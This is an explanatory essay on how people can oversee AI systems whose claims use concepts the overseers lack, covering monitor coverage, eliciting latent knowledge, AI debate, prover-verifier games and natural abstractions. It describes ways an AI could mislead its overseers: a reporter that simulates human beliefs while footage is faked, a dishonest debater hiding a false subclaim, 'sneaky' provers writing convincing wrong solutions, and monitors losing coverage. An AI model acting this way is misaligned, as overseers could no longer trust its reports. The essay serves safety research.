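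Most ordinary software has only a partial specification. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean, with proofs of only a few of its properties. The application counted as working if it passed the official test suites.

The table applies the same reasoning to some claims an overseer might want to check.

| Claim | Can people state it formally? | What a person still has to judge |
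|---|---|---|
| A program sorts any list correctly | Yes | Whether the specification is complete |
| An access policy never lets an AI agent delete its logs | Yes, for a model of the system | Whether the model includes every way to delete them |
| Changing any pixel by under 1% never changes an image classifier's answer | Yes, though it is hard to prove for large networks | Whether such changes are the ones that matter |
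| A language model never helps anyone build a weapon | Not in full | What counts as help, and in what circumstances |
| A new model is safe to release | No | Nearly everything, including how people will use it |

A developer could try to move the last two claims up the table by replacing "help" or "safe" with something a computer can check. For instance, it could define harmful answers as those that contain a banned phrase, and prove that a filter blocks them all. Even a perfect proof would not cover harmful answers that avoid those phrases.

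## Judging claims stated in concepts the overseer lacks

Suppose an AI system designs a new chemical process and reports that it is safe because a quantity called Q stays below 3. The AI defined Q itself, and no chemist has used it before. The overseers are the engineers who run the plant, and they must decide whether to start the process. All numbers in this example are invented.

Overseers could ignore any new concepts in the Riemann proof because the theorem used only familiar ones, but the claim about the reactor uses a new concept, Q. Even if a computer proved that Q never reaches 3, the engineers wouldn't know whether the reactor might explode. They need to know whether a low Q goes with the things they care about, such as an intact vessel and no toxic leak.

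### How monitors lose coverage

The plant's alarms monitor temperature, pressure and concentration because engineers know that these matter. If the AI runs the reactor in a new way and the danger now depends on Q, most failures will still eventually raise the temperature or the pressure and set off an alarm, but by then it may be too late to act. Rubrics and classifiers have the same weakness.

The engineers can handle one unfamiliar concept, such as Q, by studying it for a month and adding an alarm for it. But they will fall behind if the AI invents concepts faster than people can learn them. Suppose it introduces 20 concepts a month that matter for safety, and the engineers can write checks for five. After a year, they would have checks for only 60 of the 240 new concepts.

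The engineers can do better than 25% by starting with the concepts that the AI uses most. A few concepts may account for much of the use, as a few saved skills did in the robotics study described earlier. But a rarely used concept can still cause an accident.

No one seems to have published measurements of how fast real systems invent concepts that matter for safety. Overseers could at least track their monitors' coverage by inserting faults that involve recently invented concepts and recording how many the monitors flag. Alarm counts alone can't measure coverage, because they fall both when the monitored system gets safer and when the monitors stop detecting its faults.

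### Eliciting latent knowledge

The engineers could also set Q aside and ask the AI, in ordinary words, whether the vessel will rupture. Its internal model of the reactor may well contain the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how to train an AI to report what it knows in cases like this, a problem usually called ELK.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but in others somebody steals it and tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. They therefore consider training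 a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

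| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters match every label and score the same. Adding cases like the third would reward the human simulator, because people would label those cases wrongly. Similarly, a reporter trained on the engineers' answers might learn to predict whether the engineers would think the vessel was safe, and it would then fail in the cases where they need help.

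Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the two reporters with better data.

- One person could attack the vault and provide the labels, since the attacker knows which trick was used. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough person who checks every trick that people can think of. It would match all the labels, then miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.
- AI assistants could teach people the missing physics first. But it may cost far less to train a network to predict something than to find an explanation that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much cheaper than a system that can explain why each protein folds as it does.
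- A computer could search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might not contain diamonds or robbers at all.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising the human simulator for being complicated, since it has to include a model of human reasoning. But the direct translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, and it could become more complicated than the simulator. The report presents penalising computation time as more promising, but doesn't give a version that works in every case.

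"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" applies a strict standard, rejecting a method if there is one plausible case in which it fails. Its counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. The report says it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator.

### When the ontologies don't match

The search that loses the diamond is an example of ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. Translating the predictor's ontology into a person's is easy if the predictor records what is at each point in the vault, because a reporter can then find the diamond by checking every point. It is harder if nothing in the predictor corresponds closely to a diamond.

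Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes long-term predictions about society using principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs or desires. They worry most about messy mismatches between human and AI concepts, where people might not recognise the AI's categories as abstractions at all.

In the reactor, engineers care about a "runaway", in which a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The AI might track Q and several hundred other quantities, none of which corresponds to a runaway. Two reactors could have the same Q while only one was running away. An honest reporter would then need a long, messy rule to answer whether a reactor is running away.

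Later work has made the basic problem more precise but has done less to address the mismatch between the AI's concepts and the overseer's. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, and proves two results about training on an evaluator's feedback.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.
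2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator.

The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favor one equally capable AI over another, so a method that inspects the network's internals might avoid the problem. In other ways, the real problem is harder than the one Friedl and colleagues study. They assume that people and the AI use the same variables, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world.

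Inspecting a model's internals works only if they contain the relevant knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes two possibilities for a model that can play both a truthful and an untruthful character. Its activations might always represent the truthful character's knowledge, so researchers could read it even while the model gives false answers. Or they might represent it only when the truthful character is answering. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it. One of these studies found truth-related directions in networks without using labels.

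Evaluation-conditioned training is an attempt to draw out this knowledge. During training, the model learns to answer under several levels of oversight, from poor to good. In use, it answers as though an ideal evaluator were checking. For the reactor, the levels might be engineers with one sensor, 10 sensors and 100 sensors. The model has to extend this series to an engineer who misses nothing, but it might instead extend it to an excellent engineer who has never heard of Q, because none of the engineers in the training data had.

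### Unfolding Q and testing it

The most direct response is to replace Q with its definition. Suppose Q is the heat the reaction produces each second divided by the heat the cooling system removes. The engineers know that a vessel heats up whenever this ratio is above 1, so they would see that a limit of 3 is wrong.

Q might instead be a weighted sum over 4,000 chemical pathways. The engineers could still unfold it, as they could any explicit definition, but nobody could judge the result by reading it. They could ask for a short approximation, such as "roughly how much unreacted material has built up", and measure how often it disagrees with Q. If the two nearly always agree, the engineers can reason about the approximation instead. Where they disagree, Q may be adding something new, but the approximation can't show whether that addition is right.

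The engineers can also test Q without understanding it. Suppose they run 300 small reactions with Q below 3 and none runs away. If 1% of such reactions ran away, they would see this result only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower.

That conclusion applies only to reactions like the ones they tested. A vessel the same shape as a laboratory flask but 10 times as wide has 1,000 times the volume and only 100 times the surface area. Each litre has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat, so a limit that works in flasks could fail in the plant. The tests should also include designs that the AI has optimised, because if the AI searches a million designs for one with a low Q, it is likely to pick one for which Q is misleading.

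The most informative tests are those where Q and existing theory disagree. If standard theory rates ten designs as safe, Q rates them as dangerous, and eight of them go into runaway in a sealed test chamber, the engineers have good reason to take Q seriously. But they can only count failures they recognise, so they could miss a toxic by-product that nobody has thought to measure, just as the theft in the vault doesn't show up on camera.

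### Having two AIs debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AIs argue about a claim, breaking it into ever smaller parts until a person can judge the part still in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI submits a large change to a program. The other objects that a function returns the wrong value, and they narrow the dispute until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A person can check this without understanding the rest of the change. A dispute about Q might similarly be narrowed to a disagreement about a temperature reading.

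However, a dishonest debater can divide a claim so that one part is false but nobody can find it, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. For example, a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert separately that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but can't say which without factoring the number. If the number is large enough, that would take far too long with any publicly known method. In the reactor, a debater could assert separately that each of 1,000 combinations of temperature and pressure is safe. The opponent might have good evidence that one of them is dangerous but no idea which.

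Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent be uncertain. One AI, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. It gains only if it is right about the direction, and the gain depends on the size of the estimate's error.

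Suppose one of 10 subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match the prover on average with not much more computing power. The prover can be sure of winning with a correct argument only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely affect the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority stays the same even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error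 in the main theorem, which they corrected in a version dated July 2026.

Safety arguments are often much less stable than this, because a plant is safe only if every hazard is under control. If an argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. In such cases the protocol may reject a correct argument, or need so much computation that checking every subclaim would take less work. Rejecting a good process is better than approving a dangerous one, but few people would use a method that rejected most good ones.

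Debate also needs a person to judge the last subclaim, which the engineers can't do if every line of argument about Q ends in another claim about Q. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim, but it might have learned from data that a low Q correlates with safety without being able to break down the reasons. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate produced perfectly honest assistants, a predictor could still know things that were too hard to turn into an explanation.

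Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which debate helped language models judge more accurately, while Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, cite one in which it didn't help people who had limited time. Many of these experiments used questions about short stories, so they don't show whether a judge can follow a debate about an unfamiliar concept. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that even honest debaters can reveal information they shouldn't. For example, an AI might prove that the reactor is dangerous by describing how to make it explode, which would also tell a saboteur how to do it.

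### Training an AI to write checkable arguments

Kirchner and colleagues tried training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. They used grade-school math problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. The weaker model, the verifier, was pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation as the other.

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The stronger model, the prover, plays two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role it earns them for wrong solutions that do.
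3. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so the old tricks stop working.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports how accurately people judged a model's solutions when given 45 seconds for each. People made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as they did judging less optimised ones. When a helpful prover was trained in a game with a verifier, people could judge its solutions as accurately as they could before training, but it made only half the gain in performance. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

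The difference in ability between the two models also mattered. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A prover the same size as its verifier did well on the problems, but its solutions were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed these failures. If not, the method may stop working once AI systems are too far ahead of the people and models that check them.

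The legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions a verifier can check, may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split the prover into a solver, trained only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier without changing the answer.

| Model | Problems solved |
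|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee used small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, even though its reasons may be entirely different from the solver's. Any valid argument will do for an arithmetic problem, but the engineers might care more about the difference, since the AI's real reasons for trusting the reactor could include a mistake that the translation leaves out.

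Both studies also needed problems with known answers, and nobody knows in advance whether a new chemical process is safe. A developer could train the AI on old processes and hope that it still writes checkable arguments about new ones. The mathematics problems also didn't need new concepts. A verifier that doesn't understand Q would tend to reward arguments that avoid it. If the AI could make an equally accurate case without Q, the engineers wouldn't need Q. If accuracy fell, they would have to accept worse predictions or learn the concept, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's.

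### Do capable minds form the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if people and AI systems tended to form the same concepts, as John Wentworth has proposed they do. Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* summarises the idea. An abstraction keeps the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, which is usually a small fraction of the total. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would form roughly the same ones.

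*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a limited version of this. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. A concept is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once you know the concept's value, neither part gives you any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the concept's value from either part alone.

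The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, the molecules in one region tell you almost nothing about those in a distant one. Suppose another agent has its own concept that fully explains how the two regions are related. That concept must account for all the information the regions share, including the temperature, so it must determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only concepts that meet both conditions come with this guarantee.

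Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, but small departures cause only small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

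Q would be a natural latent if engineers could work it out from either half of the reactor and the halves had nothing else in common. The engineers' existing concepts would then determine Q, as long as those concepts fully explained how the halves are related, but somebody would still have to find the translation. The theorem also requires the engineers and the AI to make the same predictions about the two halves. This is a serious limitation, because an AI is most likely to need a new concept where it predicts better than people do.

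Wentworth and Lorell argue that a lot of convergence already happens in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have most of the concepts. Researchers find human-like concepts inside neural networks and can merge parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on one shared way of representing reality as they become more capable.

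Researchers spent much of 2026 arguing about the evidence for that hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, which makes a good match easier to find. The researchers estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairs of items, such as images and captions, and corrected the scores for it. After the correction, the networks still tended to place the same items close together, but most of the apparent convergence in their overall structure disappeared.

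Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this correction can hide convergence. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. The trend with language-model size kept its original direction when they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of taking the best match, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks also agree on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models they studied join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this agreement mostly repeats the evidence about neighbours.

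If the engineers and the AI agreed on which reactors were similar, the engineers could look up what happened to the ones most like theirs. But this agreement wouldn't tell them how close their reactor was to the danger limit, and the claim that Q is below 3 depends on that distance.

The networks may also agree for reasons that don't apply to Q. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Even if the similarity is real, most of these networks learned from text and pictures that people made, so they could share human concepts that not every capable mind would form.

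An AI and its overseers may also form different concepts because they can observe different things. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first might form the concept "blue". A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the two systems have different information, but an AI and its overseers often do too. An AI that reads 5,000 sensors at once could form concepts that engineers watching 20 dials would have no reason to form.

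The 2023 critique *Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical account of those abstractions. The engineers could test the first claim for Q without deciding which mathematical account is right. They could train another model, with a different design, on the same reactor records without any mention of Q, and check whether a simple formula can recover Q from its activations. If it can, Q probably reflects a real pattern in the records rather than a quirk of one network. But if the records don't include any large vessels, both models could have learned a pattern that holds only in small ones, so the engineers would still have to find out whether 3 is the right limit for the plant.
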